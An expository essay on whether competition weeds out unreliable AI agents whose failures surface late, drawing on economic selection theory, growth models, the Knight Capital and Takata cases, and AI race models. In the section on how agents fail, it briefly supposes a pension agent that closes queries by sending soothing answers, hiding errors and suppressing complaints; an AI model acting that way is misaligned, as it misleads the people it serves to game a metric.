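# Can market selection filter out unreliable AI agents when their failures arrive late?

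## How competition is meant to remove unreliable AI agents

Market selection is the process by which profitable firms and practices grow while unprofitable ones shrink or disappear, and it is the usual reason for expecting competition to remove unreliable artificial intelligence (AI) agents. Suppose two firms run payroll and pensions for other employers. Both use AI agents to read employment records, apply the pension scheme's rules, answer members' questions and send out the money. The careful firm pays people to recalculate a sample of the records by hand, tests each new version of its agent on difficult past cases before using it on live ones, and keeps a log of what the agent did. The careless firm does none of this. Whether its managers knowingly accepted the risk or never considered it, the firm has lower costs and can quote a lower price.

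Suppose the careless firm's agent pays everyone's wages twice on its first morning. The client's finance office sees the overdrawn account within minutes and may well move to the careful firm when the contract runs out. Suppose instead that the agent misreads the rule on career breaks and credits some pension scheme members with too few years of service. Every monthly statement looks fine, so the members don't find out until they retire, which for some of them is fifteen years away. The lag is the time between deploying an agent and someone noticing its harm. It is much easier to argue for leaving unreliable agents to the market when the lag is short, as with the wages, than when it is long, as with the pensions.

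### Agents and the ways they fail

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps on someone's behalf, with little supervision of each step. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give the example of Google's Deep Research in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of how agents may affect digital markets. Deep Research takes a request in ordinary language, searches the web, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes a report, without a person approving the steps in between. An ordinary academic search engine automates the retrieval but leaves the reasoning to the user.

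An agent involves two kinds of firm, a developer and a deployer. The developer builds the underlying AI model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The deployer uses the agent in its own business or sells the agent's services to others; Shahidi and colleagues name Decagon, Harvey and Sierra as companies that adapt other firms' models for particular uses. A developer that sells its own agents is both. Training a model takes a large fixed outlay, while the cost of running agents is mostly proportional to use. The bigger problem for market selection is that a fault can start with the developer and show up in the deployer's accounts. The two pension firms are deployers, and they could easily be running on the same model.

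A brittle agent works in ordinary conditions but fails in unusual ones. The pension agent is brittle if it gets forty years of steady employment right but miscounts for a woman who left, came back part-time and changed her name. A misaligned agent pursues something other than what its users or makers intended. Shahidi and colleagues describe two reasons an agent can miss what its user wants: people cannot spell out their wishes for every case, and the agent can misread the wishes they do spell out. A pension agent trained to close queries quickly might do so by sending soothing answers.

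"Unreliable" covers both faults, and for most purposes the difference doesn't matter in a market, since a wrong pension costs the same whichever fault caused it. But one fault can take longer to discover than the other, and the soothing answers would also reduce the complaints that might have revealed the error.

### Survival by profit

The economic argument goes back to Armen Alchian's 1950 paper, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian began by criticizing the textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. Under uncertainty, he pointed out, each choice has a spread of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. If one choice has a higher average result but a wider spread than another, it makes no sense to ask which is the maximum. (The careless and the careful pension firm may be facing that pair of choices.) So managers can't use "maximize profit" as a guide to what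 they should do.

Alchian avoided this problem by setting aside what managers intend. Whatever its reasoning, a firm survives if it makes profits and disappears if it suffers losses. He illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the travelers will later be found, even though none of them planned anything, and what will happen if the gasoline moves to another road.

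This argument is attractive when applied to AI because nobody has to settle what alignment is or devise a decisive test for it. A deployer that keeps logs out of habit does as well as one that keeps them because its engineers have thought hard about rare failures. If keeping logs is profitable, firms that keep them will take over the industry.

Alchian also put limits on the argument, which its later users have tended to drop. Firms profit by being better than their actual competitors, so if every pension administrator is careless, the least careless one does well even though its work may still be poor. He added that the more uncertain the world, the greater the chance that profits go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful. To show how long luck can last, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second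 for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long life in business is therefore weak evidence of skill until one knows how many firms started out. Judging a practice only by those who used it and have not yet failed is an error called survivorship bias.

Milton Friedman made a bolder claim in 1953. He held that selection lets economists treat firms as if they maximized their expected returns, whether habit, chance or something else actually drives them. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a survey of evolutionary thinking about firms, treats this as the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's as much milder, because Alchian claimed only that survivors would be better than their rivals. But Friedman also wrote that a business that behaves badly loses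 resources and can then carry on only if somebody adds resources from outside. This is a large exception in an industry where investors are willing to cover losses for years.

### What selection has to hold on to

Sidney Winter, an economist who later helped found the modern evolutionary school, wrote his doctoral dissertation on whether Friedman's conclusion follows. It does under some assumptions. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), Winter recalls that the result in his models was sensitive to several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

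Market selection depends on whether behavior lasts. Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization* traces this point to Edith Penrose's 1952 criticism of Alchian. Selection takes time, and if a firm acts at random, its losses this year don't help predict its conduct next year. Driving it out of business then removes no particular kind of conduct from the industry. Winter therefore separated a firm's actions from the rules that produce them, such as its rules for setting prices or deciding on investment. Because rules persist, the effects of selection can accumulate. But profit and loss select among rules only through the actions those rules have produced so far.

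Winter worked out an odd consequence of this in a simple model. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing once every remaining firm breaks even. Some of these firms can have inferior rules, because at the price that happens to prevail they do no worse than the firm with the best rule. The pension firms are in a similar position in any year without a failure. Their results are nearly the same even though their rules differ greatly, except that the careless firm has spent less.

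Good behavior must also spread. For Alchian, the economic counterpart of heredity is imitation, in which firms copy whatever the visible successes have in common. Rivals can see the careless pension firm's prices and growth, but they cannot easily see the checks it skips or the ones the careful firm runs in its back office, so they may copy the wrong practices. With AI agents, a product can also keep its name and reputation after the developer replaces the underlying model, although the behavior that earned that reputation may have changed. Selection does lasting good only if the careful firm's safeguards survive such replacements and the departure of the people who designed them.

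### Losses, departing customers and dearer capital

Early writers on selection were rather vague about how a bad firm leaves the market. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, find two mechanisms in the literature, both of which work through the firm's money.

In the simpler case, the firm loses money. It refunds the double wages, pays people to correct the accounts and perhaps settles a lawsuit. If it funds itself from retained earnings, repeated losses use them up and the firm closes. Meanwhile, a profitable rival has earnings to reinvest.

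Investors also put pressure on unreliable firms. Lenders charge higher interest to a firm they have come to distrust, and shareholders decline to put in more money. Unlike losses, this pressure can begin before anything has gone wrong. Blume and Easley note that if markets were complete (so that people could trade on every possible future event) and investors' expectations were correct, badly run firms would never raise money, and selection would be instant. If some investors have mistaken expectations, they may fund such firms, whose survival then depends on how those investors fare.

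Customers are a third channel, probably the most familiar one for a service business. A client whose wages were paid twice can leave even if the firm repays all the money, or stay and insist on a lower price. Like investors, customers could in principle act early. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how well agents perform, some of it from benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and some from word of mouth. They also expect buyers to worry, rightly, that sellers will tune their agents to the tests. A customer who wants to leave also faces a switching cost, meaning whatever it must spend or give up to change supplier. This cost varies by service, and is higher for moving thirty years of pension records than for changing office cleaners.

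### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

This can happen very fast. Knight Capital was an American financial firm that routed stock orders from large brokers, including TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, to the exchanges. The Associated Press reported in *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* that the firm oversaw trading in 524 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Its order router was conventional software, not an AI agent, but it acted on customers' behalf at great speed without anyone approving each step.

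According to an investigation by the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, Knight moved a section of the router's code in 2005, which left one function defective. Knight no longer intended to use that function but never removed it. In late July 2012, the firm made a mistake while installing new code in the same router to prepare for a new exchange program. When the market opened on August 1, certain orders triggered the old function, and the router could no longer detect when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight traded over 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions. The episode cost it more than $460 million.

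Finextra reported in *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* that a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy and that it later merged with a competitor, Getco. The regulator's $12 million penalty came more than a year after the trading loss, which was about 38 times as large. Most of the punishment therefore came through the market, and it fell on the kind of firm that market selection is meant to penalize. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left the firm, such as a check of outgoing orders against incoming ones. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and did not act on them.

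Knight's case is about as good an example as anyone who trusts competition to discipline AI agents could find, but only its last stage was quick. The losses came within days of the faulty installation, but seven years after the change that broke the function. During those years, the defect cost Knight nothing and gave customers and investors no reason to go elsewhere. The rescue also illustrates Friedman's exception, because outside money kept alive a business that its own losses would have closed.

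### What the argument takes for granted

Knight's own router clearly caused its loss, which was in dollars and fell on Knight itself. The careless pension firm's failure might have none of these features. The argument that competition will remove unreliable agents rests on six premises, and a long lag before failures appear could weaken any of them.

1. The careful firm is still in business when the failure comes. A long lag gives the careless firm years of lower costs in which to undercut it.

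2. Failures do not strike all rivals alike. Given enough time, rivals may copy one another's shortcuts or settle on the same model, and then no sound competitor is left to take over the customers.

3. Buyers can tell good agents from bad. Until the late failures begin, both kinds of agent may have spotless records.

4. The loss falls on the firm that caused it. A lag leaves time to pass the risk to someone else, and the short pensions hurt the retired members before they hurt anybody's profits.

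5. That firm still exists and can pay. By the time the members retire it may have closed, or paid out its earnings to owners who have since moved on.

6. Customers identify the cause and leave. After fifteen years the logs may be gone and a newer agent may be doing the work, while the cost of switching has grown with every year of records.

The argument can hold even if parts of this list are weak. Knight's trading loss alone nearly destroyed the firm, regardless of what the brokers who sent it orders thought. And if buyers or lenders could recognize a badly safeguarded agent at deployment, they would refuse it or charge for the risk immediately, and the lag before failure would hardly matter. If they cannot, the market can punish the careless firm only after the agent fails. That firm must then still be solvent, and a careful rival must still be in business, when the harm comes to light,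 which may be long after the careless firm saved money on safeguards.

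## When the careless firm grows before its failures arrive

Whether the careful pension firm survives until the short pensions are discovered depends on how quickly careless firms grow in the meantime and how often they fail. It also depends, more than one might expect, on where their customers go after a failure.

### Growth against failure

Take an industry with many careful and many careless firms. The surviving careless firms grow at a rate *a* each year because they charge less and win more clients. (Being early may widen the gap, if the first supplier to sign up a client tends to keep it.) Careful firms grow at a lower rate *b*. Each year a share *h* of the surviving careless firms suffers a ruinous failure, and *h* is the failure rate. The careless group's size is then multiplied by (1 − h)(1 + a) each year and the careful group's by 1 + b. The careless firms gain market share whenever

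(1 − h)(1 + a) > 1 + b.

Let *a* be 30% and *b* be 10%, round numbers rather than estimates for any real industry. The two groups grow at the same rate when 1 − h equals 1.10/1.30, so the break-even failure rate is about 15%. At a failure rate of 10%, the careless group still grows by 17% a year, since 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. If the groups start with equal shares, the careless group has about 65% of the market after ten years.

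Every careless firm still fails eventually. With a tenth of them failing each year, each has a 35% chance of lasting ten years, a 12% chance of lasting twenty and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. Carelessness spreads anyway, because the survivors' growth more than makes up for the firms that fail. This requires enough careless firms, or enough new ones, to keep the whole group from disappearing.

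If there is a five-year lag in which nobody fails, and each group starts with 100 units of business, the careless firms reach 371 and the careful ones 161. The careless firms then have about 70% of the market. When failures begin at 20% a year, well above the break-even rate, the careless group's growth drops to 4% a year, while the careful group grows by 10%. The careless share falls, but the groups take about 15 years to become equal again, some twenty years after the agents went into use. A ten-year lag would double the recovery to about thirty years, though the break-even failure rate would stay the same.

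Market share also makes the recovery look better than it is. The careless group's business keeps growing during those 15 years, and by the time the shares are equal it is nearly seven times its starting size. It shrinks only if the failure rate is above 23%. The pension scheme members should care more about the amount of business the careless group does than about its market share, because the number of wrong pensions depends on how much careless work there is.

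So far, the model has assumed that a failed firm's customers do not all move to careful rivals. They either leave the market or divide themselves between the two groups in proportion to size, and both versions give the same market shares. Changing this assumption changes the results a great deal:

| Where a failed firm's customers go | Failure rate 10%, no lag | Failure rate 20%, after a five-year lag |
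|---|---|---|
| All to careful firms | Careless share settles at 35% | Equal shares after 2 years |
| To both groups, in proportion to size | Careless share rises toward 100% | Equal shares after 15 years |
| All to other careless firms | Careless share rises toward 100%, faster | Careless share keeps rising |

If all these customers went to careful firms, selection would work quickly, even after a lag, but it still wouldn't remove carelessness at the lower failure rate. As careless firms become rarer, their failures release fewer customers, and careful firms lose that source of growth. If the customers instead pick the next-cheapest supplier, failures don't slow the spread of careless firms. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether customers learn why their supplier failed. An employer whose pension administrator collapses will ask for new bids, and the lowest may well come from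 another careless firm.

### How long the careful firm can wait

The careful firms in this model lose market share but still cover their costs. With price competition, they may not. Suppose the careless firms cut their prices to their own costs, and a careful firm has to match them to keep its clients. If it has $20 million in reserves and loses $5 million a year, it runs out of money after four years. If the careless firms' first failures come after year five, the careful firm will have closed before it can take over their clients.

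The careful firm would have needed $25 million to last five years. To last until a pension error surfaced after fifteen years, it would have needed $75 million. Once the last careful firm has closed, failures at careless firms cannot restore its market share, however frequent they are. Somebody has to start a new careful firm, without the old one's clients or experienced staff.

A large careless firm may have a reason to drive out careful rivals before its own failures arrive. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* shows that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals by giving up some of its own profit, if doing so hurts them more. For example, the careless firm could start a price war that costs it a little but uses up the careful firm's reserves.

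The growth model also assumes that each group's growth rate stays the same whatever its share of the market. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes a market with two kinds of traders, disciplined traders and those who follow rules of thumb, in which each kind does better or worse depending on how common the other is. If each kind benefits when the other is common, the market settles at a mixture, with 37.5% disciplined traders in the worked example. If each kind makes conditions worse for the other, the same 37.5% becomes a tipping point, and disciplined traders take over if their share is above it and disappear if it is below.

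The top row of the table resembles the first case, because careful firms there grow by gaining the customers who leave careless firms after failures. Price competition seems closer to the second case, since a careful firm can hold its price more easily when most of its rivals also pay for safeguards. If so, a lag could do permanent damage, because careful firms' share could fall below the tipping point before anything has failed.

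### Profit and survival in economic theory

The simplest version of the optimistic view is a model that Winter published with Richard Nelson in 1982, in which firms grow out of retained earnings and the most profitable eventually dominate. Blume and Easley point out in their survey that Nelson and Winter held prices fixed and gave every firm the same technology, so one kind of firm was always the fittest. A lag makes growth from retained earnings favor the wrong firm, because those earnings reflect only the profits made so far. Until the pensions fall due, the firm that skipped the checks has the most to reinvest.

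*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models a market in which prices respond to what firms produce, and part of the optimistic result still holds. If two firms have equally patient owners, the one with the consistently higher return drives out the other. Patience matters because a patient owner reinvests more, and can outlast a better-run rival whose owner spends the profits.

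But efficient firms can still lose, as one of their examples shows. Four firms turn the same input into two goods, X and Y. From one unit of input, the first specialist makes 1 unit of X and 0.1 of Y, and the second makes 0.05 of X and 1 of Y. The other two firms are less specialized. The third makes 0.9 of X and 0.15 of Y, and the fourth makes 0.3 of X and 0.7 of Y. The specialists are the efficient pair. If they split a unit of input 30:70, they produce 0.335 of X and 0.73 of Y, more of both than the fourth firm makes.

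The problem arises when customers want the two goods in nearly fixed proportions. A specialist that has grown too large produces so much of its good that the price collapses, and the firm loses much of its capital. The next year the other specialist is too large. In simulations where the goods are complementary enough, both specialists disappear and only the inefficient firms remain. An efficient newcomer that starts with a third of the industry's capital loses it too. If the specialists merged, they would win, because a single owner would balance their output.

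This example shows that surviving firms need not be the more efficient ones, even when every firm can see prices one period ahead. It isn't direct evidence about careless firms, because nobody in it hides a risk and the only lag is the one period that production takes. It also leaves out investors, who might fund an efficient firm through a bad year. Blume and Easley later found that complete markets do select for investors with correct beliefs if all investors are equally patient.

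Uncertainty causes a different problem because it can leave a firm without cash. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings vary randomly. Its owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit here means the expected total of all payouts, with later ones discounted. To maximize it, the owner lets the reserve grow to a certain level and pays out everything above that. Each extra dollar in reserve adds less safety than the one before, so beyond that level the owner gains more by paying the dollar out.

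A long enough run of losses can exhaust any reserve with a ceiling, and given unlimited time, such a run will come. Dutta and Radner prove that the profit-maximizing firm fails in finite time with probability one. An owner who pays out less has a chance of never failing. If payouts are a constant *w* a year, below average earnings *m*, that chance is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s),

where *y* is the starting reserve and *s* is the variance of a year's earnings. Take a reserve of 20, average earnings of 5 and a variance of 40. An owner who pays out 4 a year has a 63% chance of surviving forever, and one who pays out 3 has an 86% chance. At 5, the chance is zero.

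An owner who hoards cash can still attract investors if the firm's business could earn more than the market return, because the owner can give investors that return and still build up reserves. Dutta and Radner conclude that after enough time, almost none of the surviving firms will be profit maximizers, though this could take centuries. They concede that a buyer might take over a firm with too much cash, but they expect the cost of a takeover to limit this threat. Their conclusion also fails if rivals can instantly copy the most productive firm without limit.

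A pension firm can therefore be careful with its records without being careful with its money. If it recalculates its records by hand but pays all its spare cash to shareholders, a four-year price war may put it out of business. Dutta and Radner count surviving firms, not the customers they serve, and their firms compete for investment but not for customers. This limits how much their result can reassure someone who trusts markets, even though the firms that last are those that put survival ahead of payouts. Their preliminary work suggests that when firms compete for customers, profit maximizers could either survive or fail.

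Kuhle (2015) observes in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* that when a risky choice brings faster growth, players who maximize their own chance of survival end up as a marginal part of the population. Similarly, in the growth model at a failure rate of 10%, the careful firms never fail, but their market share shrinks every year.

Kuhle illustrates the main argument with passengers who choose between a well-maintained ferry and a leaking one. All the rational passengers board the good ferry, while the others are spread across both. If the good ferry sinks, every rational passenger drowns, but some of the others survive. In the formal model, technology A is the right choice in each period with a probability above one half, and technology B is right otherwise. Firms that choose wrongly go out of business. If the probability is 90%, the firms that always choose A have a 35% chance of lasting ten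 periods, and they all survive or all fail together. Firms that toss a coin have worse odds individually, but some of them always choose correctly.

"Always" is true only because the model has an unlimited number of firms. If a thousand firms toss coins, about half drop out each period and roughly one is left after ten periods. In a real industry, the coin-tossers would probably disappear before the rational firms did. The model is therefore a poor reason to expect foolish firms to win, but a better one to worry when all the careful firms depend on the same safeguard.

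### Takata's cheaper inflator

The airbag industry had a careful supplier, a cheaper rival and a lag of many years before failures appeared. In the late 1990s Takata, a Japanese supplier, designed a much cheaper airbag whose inflator, the part that fills it with gas in a crash, used ammonium nitrate, a volatile compound. General Motors asked its existing supplier, the Swedish-American company Autoliv, to match the cheaper design or risk losing General Motors' business.

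Former Autoliv scientists gave this account to The New York Times, in an investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News (2016). One of them, Linda Rink, recalled hearing that Takata's inflators were as much as 30% cheaper per module, a saving of several dollars per airbag. Autoliv's chemists took Takata's airbags apart, identified the compound and refused to use it. When they set off a mock inflator of the same kind, it destroyed the test equipment. GM and Autoliv would not comment on these dealings, and a Honda spokesman denied that the industry understood the danger at the time.

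Several other carmakers that bought from Autoliv began using Takata's new airbags in the early to mid-2000s. A third supplier, TRW, tried to use ammonium nitrate safely by freeze-drying it, fitting a pressure release valve and using advanced welding to keep the inflators airtight. These safeguards were not cost-effective, according to the Anchorage Daily News, and TRW phased out the compound in 2006. The price advantage that won Takata its orders apparently depended on doing without such precautions.

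Takata had reasons to take the risk. Explosions at its inflator plant in 1997 had forced it to buy inflators from competitors, and its American business was struggling. In a later report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, its American subsidiary TK Holdings (2016) admitted that some inflators had ruptured in production tests in 2000, and that the final test reports to carmakers left out failures or contained altered results. The company maintained that it had fixed the cause of those ruptures and that the later ones had a different cause, which the carmakers' required tests could not have predicted. It may be right about the tests, but Autoliv's chemists had rejected the compound without waiting for years of heat and humidity to act on it.

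Production began in June 2000. In 2003, a driver's inflator ruptured in Switzerland, and Takata decided that it had probably contained too much propellant. Takata learned of a second rupture in 2005 and tentatively treated that as an anomaly as well. It learned of three more in 2007, and the first recall followed in 2008. Over the next five years, Takata blamed a press that compacted the propellant too weakly, a reject mechanism that workers could turn off, and propellant left out in damp air over weekends.

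Then, in August 2013, an inflator ruptured in Florida, and none of these explanations covered it. By May 2014, almost fourteen years after production began, TK Holdings had come to suspect long exposure to very humid air. In February 2016, ten carmakers also attributed the ruptures to humidity, combined with design and manufacturing problems and ammonium nitrate (Fortune, 2016).

Customers were slow to leave even then. The Anchorage Daily News reported that in August 2016 seven carmakers were still installing Takata airbags that contained ammonium nitrate in new models, and that some replacements for recalled airbags contained it too. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017 with $9.85 billion in liabilities, according to bad.technology's *Takata Airbag Inflators Spray Shrapnel at Drivers*. Claims Journal (2024) reported that by September 2024 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States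 and carmakers had recalled more than 100 million vehicles worldwide.

### Does Autoliv's survival support the optimist?

Autoliv survived and prospered. In a talk published by MOI Global (2014), an investor described it as slowly gaining market share over the previous decade, which includes most of the years when Takata's defect was still unexplained. Autoliv's *Annual Report 2015* put its share of the world market for passive safety products, such as airbags and seatbelts, at 39%. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) put that share at 44% and reported record sales of $10.8 billion. GM accounted for 5% of those sales, so the ultimatum of the 1990s did not permanently end the relationship.

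The recall brought Autoliv new business. The company expected to deliver 30 million replacement inflators between 2015 and 2018, according to Gardner Business Media's *Autoliv Profits Rise 9%* (2016). Its managers also reported winning lasting new business, and Just Auto quoted them on historically high orders for passive safety products.

This supports the first premise, that the careful firm is still in the market when the failure comes. The model's growth rates, 30% against 10%, don't describe this industry. Takata's lower price won orders but didn't let it outgrow Autoliv.

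Autoliv was an unusually durable firm, though. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2015, airbags made up about 55% of its $9.2 billion in sales. The rest came from seatbelts and electronics, and its customers included the world's largest carmakers. Those figures date from well after GM's ultimatum, but they suggest how such a supplier can lose an airbag contract and stay in business. A company that made only inflators, mostly for GM, would have been closer to the firm with $20 million in reserves, as would a start-up that sells only pension administration by AI agents.

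A careless practice can also spread even when a careful firm survives. By TK Holdings' own account, carmakers bought hundreds of millions of ammonium nitrate inflators from Takata and its affiliates after 2000. Autoliv could hold its share of the market for safety products while the dangerous design spread from no cars to an enormous number of them, which mattered more to drivers than Autoliv's market share.

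Takata's customers also did not all move to its most careful rival. NHTSA listed Autoliv, Daicel, ZF-TRW and Takata itself as suppliers of replacement inflators. Roughly 100 million inflators were recalled, so Autoliv's expected 30 million made up something like 30% of the replacements, which is no more than its ordinary share of the market. That is closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one. Limited capacity was part of the reason. Autoliv could usually adjust its production within weeks or months, but it warned that this might take longer after a major recall of a competitor's product.

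The market did not remove Takata by itself. In November 2014, NHTSA asked the company to support a nationwide recall of certain driver airbags. Takata declined, arguing that the data did not justify it. It agreed to national recalls only in May 2015, when it also accepted a consent order from the regulator. It's hard to know how long carmakers would have kept buying from Takata without that pressure.

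Autoliv's case therefore shows only that a large supplier with other products can refuse a dangerous shortcut and outlast the rival that takes it. That rival, Takata, went bankrupt 17 years after production began, and its airbags remained in use after that. In February 2026, the maker of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles told the owners of about 225,000 of them not to drive until a dealer had replaced the Takata airbags (CollisionWeek, *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles*, 2026). Dealership Guy reported from CARFAX data that more than 4.8 million vehicles of all makes on American roads still had the defective inflators.

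## Why rivals deploy early and can fail together

The argument for market selection assumes that failures do not affect all rivals alike. If Autoliv had matched Takata's cheaper design when General Motors asked it to, its airbags might well have ruptured in the same humid places, and carmakers would have had no safer supplier to switch to.

The growth model's result depends on its assumption that careful firms never fail. If 10% of them failed each year, the careless firms' break-even failure rate would rise from about 15% to 24%. If both groups failed at the same rate, the failures would cancel out, and the careless firms would gain market share however often they failed.

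Two connected causes can expose rivals to failure at the same time. They may all deploy before anyone knows whether the technology is safe, or they may all deploy much the same technology.

### Two firms and a technology that may be unsafe

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, present a two-period model in which two firms each choose when to release an AI technology. A firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns a profit of 1 in each period in which the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes a disaster as soon as the firm deploys it, and the firm pays L in liability. The harm to society may be much larger than L.

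A firm that waits can use the first period for testing. The test never flags a safe technology as unsafe, and it detects an unsafe one with probability β, so a clean result makes safety more likely but doesn't prove it. The firms' risks may also be correlated, with a correlation ρ that ranges from 0, when the risks are unrelated, to 1, when the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The probability that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

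The last ingredient is a first-mover advantage. If one firm deploys first and its technology proves safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the other firm enters. Choi and colleagues give several reasons for this. Users' corrections and unusual requests help improve a product, which then attracts more users. A developer with better models can use them to build the next ones faster. An agent that has learned a customer's habits is also hard to replace. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the advantage from user data is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when learning soon levels off.

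Deploying for a single period is worth E = (1 − λ) − λL on average. Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases where E is negative, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would stay out. Suppose first that tests are perfect. Early deployment then reveals nothing that a test would not, and the two firms would earn most between them by waiting. But a firm that goes first can expect to gain

P = δ(k − ½) × (probability that both technologies are safe),

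where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. The probability appears because being first only helps against a rival that later turns up with a safe product.

If P is larger than the expected loss from deploying, which is −E, each firm deploys at once whatever the other does. This is a race to the bottom, since both firms would earn more if neither deployed early. If P is smaller than the loss but larger than half of it, each firm does what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both deploying are stable outcomes. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that deploy together split the market, and the expected loss with it. If P is less than half the loss, both firms wait.

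Some invented numbers show how the race works. Let a safe technology earn $100 million a period and an unsafe one cost $450 million, with a 20% chance of being unsafe. Then E is 80 − 90, a loss of $10 million. Let the first mover keep 65% of the market, and let the two periods count equally. Each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars, is:

| What the firm and its rival do in the first period | Unrelated risks | Correlation of 0.5 |
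|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 48.0 | 44.0 |
| The firm deploys, its rival waits | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| The firm waits, its rival deploys | 38.4 | 33.2 |
| Both deploy | 43.0 | 39.0 |

With unrelated risks, a firm has no reason to deploy first, though it will follow a rival that does. With a correlation of 0.5, a firm earns more by deploying whether its rival waits (44.8 against 44) or deploys (39 against 33.2). Both firms therefore deploy and earn 39 each, although they would earn 44 each if both waited. If the first mover kept only 55% of the market, both would wait in either column.

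Sharing a risk makes firms hurry because a firm whose own technology is safe can then expect its rival's to be safe too, and so expects to have to compete for customers. In the example, the correlation raises the chance that both technologies are safe from 64% to 72%. It also triples the chance that both are unsafe, from 4% to 12%, and halves the chance that exactly one is unsafe, from 32% to 16%. The market can select a good firm over a bad one only when exactly one fails, so the similarity that causes the race also makes such selection less likely.

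### When each firm waits for the other

Rivals can also wait too long when tests are poor and the risks are closely related, because each can learn from the other's deployment without taking the risk itself. Suppose the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, tests catch 70% of faults and a failure costs $700 million, with the other numbers unchanged. A firm that deploys alone expects to lose $8 million, while its rival, which watches the result before risking anything, expects to earn $28 million. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and test, and each expects to earn $4.3 million. If one of them had deployed, their combined expected earnings would have been $20 million.

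Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In the version of their model where a failure costs as much as one period's profit, competition can cause a race when λ is slightly above one half, and insufficient entry when λ is higher. When λ is above about 73%, nobody deploys early, with or without competition. If λ is below two thirds, a large enough first-mover advantage makes rivals race instead of wait.

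When tests are poor, early deployment may be the best way for both firms to learn how reliable their agents are. As tests improve, waiting becomes better for the two firms jointly, but each may still want to deploy first. If the harm to society is large enough and the two periods are weighted equally, early deployment by both is bad for society as well as for the firms' joint profit.

### What changes when nobody learns in time

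Both results depend on the model's assumption that a disaster comes in the same period as deployment. By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether a deployed technology is safe, and a firm whose technology has failed withdraws it. Choi and colleagues note that the information gained from deployment would be worthless if the firm could not withdraw the technology. It would also be worthless if the firm did not know that it needed to withdraw it.

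They do not model a long lag, but the direction of its effect is fairly easy to work out from their set-up. Suppose that each period of using an unsafe agent costs a firm in the table $450 million ten years later, with risks still unrelated and tests still perfect. Discounted at 8% a year, that is $208 million today, or about $42 million after allowing for the 20% chance that the agent is unsafe. In the meantime, an unsafe agent earns the same $100 million as a safe one. Deploying for one period is now worth about $58 million instead of a loss of $10 million. Over both periods, the firms can together expect about $117 million from deploying at once and $96 million from testing first.

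Both firms would therefore deploy early even if they could make a binding agreement to wait. Because failures arrive late, early deployment is in both firms' interest, and the people who depend on the agents bear the risk. Without that lag, racing would hurt the firms themselves, which would give them a reason to want a common rule.

The lag also changes who benefits from deploying first. In the model, an early firm keeps its larger market share only if its technology proves safe, so the advantage is partly a reward for safety. If the fault takes fifteen years to appear, a careless pension firm keeps its early clients just as a careful one would. Waiting for a rival's result also becomes pointless, because the rival's first period looks the same whether or not its technology is safe.

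Good tests could make up for this, but a short period of testing is likely to miss a fault that takes years to emerge. Takata's American subsidiary made the same point about the tests that carmakers required of its inflators.

### More firms and shared disasters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of rivals affects the risk of catastrophe. Firms in the model race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

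When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few competitors and raises it when there are many.

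In Choi and colleagues' model, if one of the two firms fails, the other takes the whole market, which is how selection is supposed to work. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a catastrophe leaves no winner, and a firm's caution protects its competitors as much as itself. This second model fits a disaster that reaches every firm, but applies less to a wrong pension payment.

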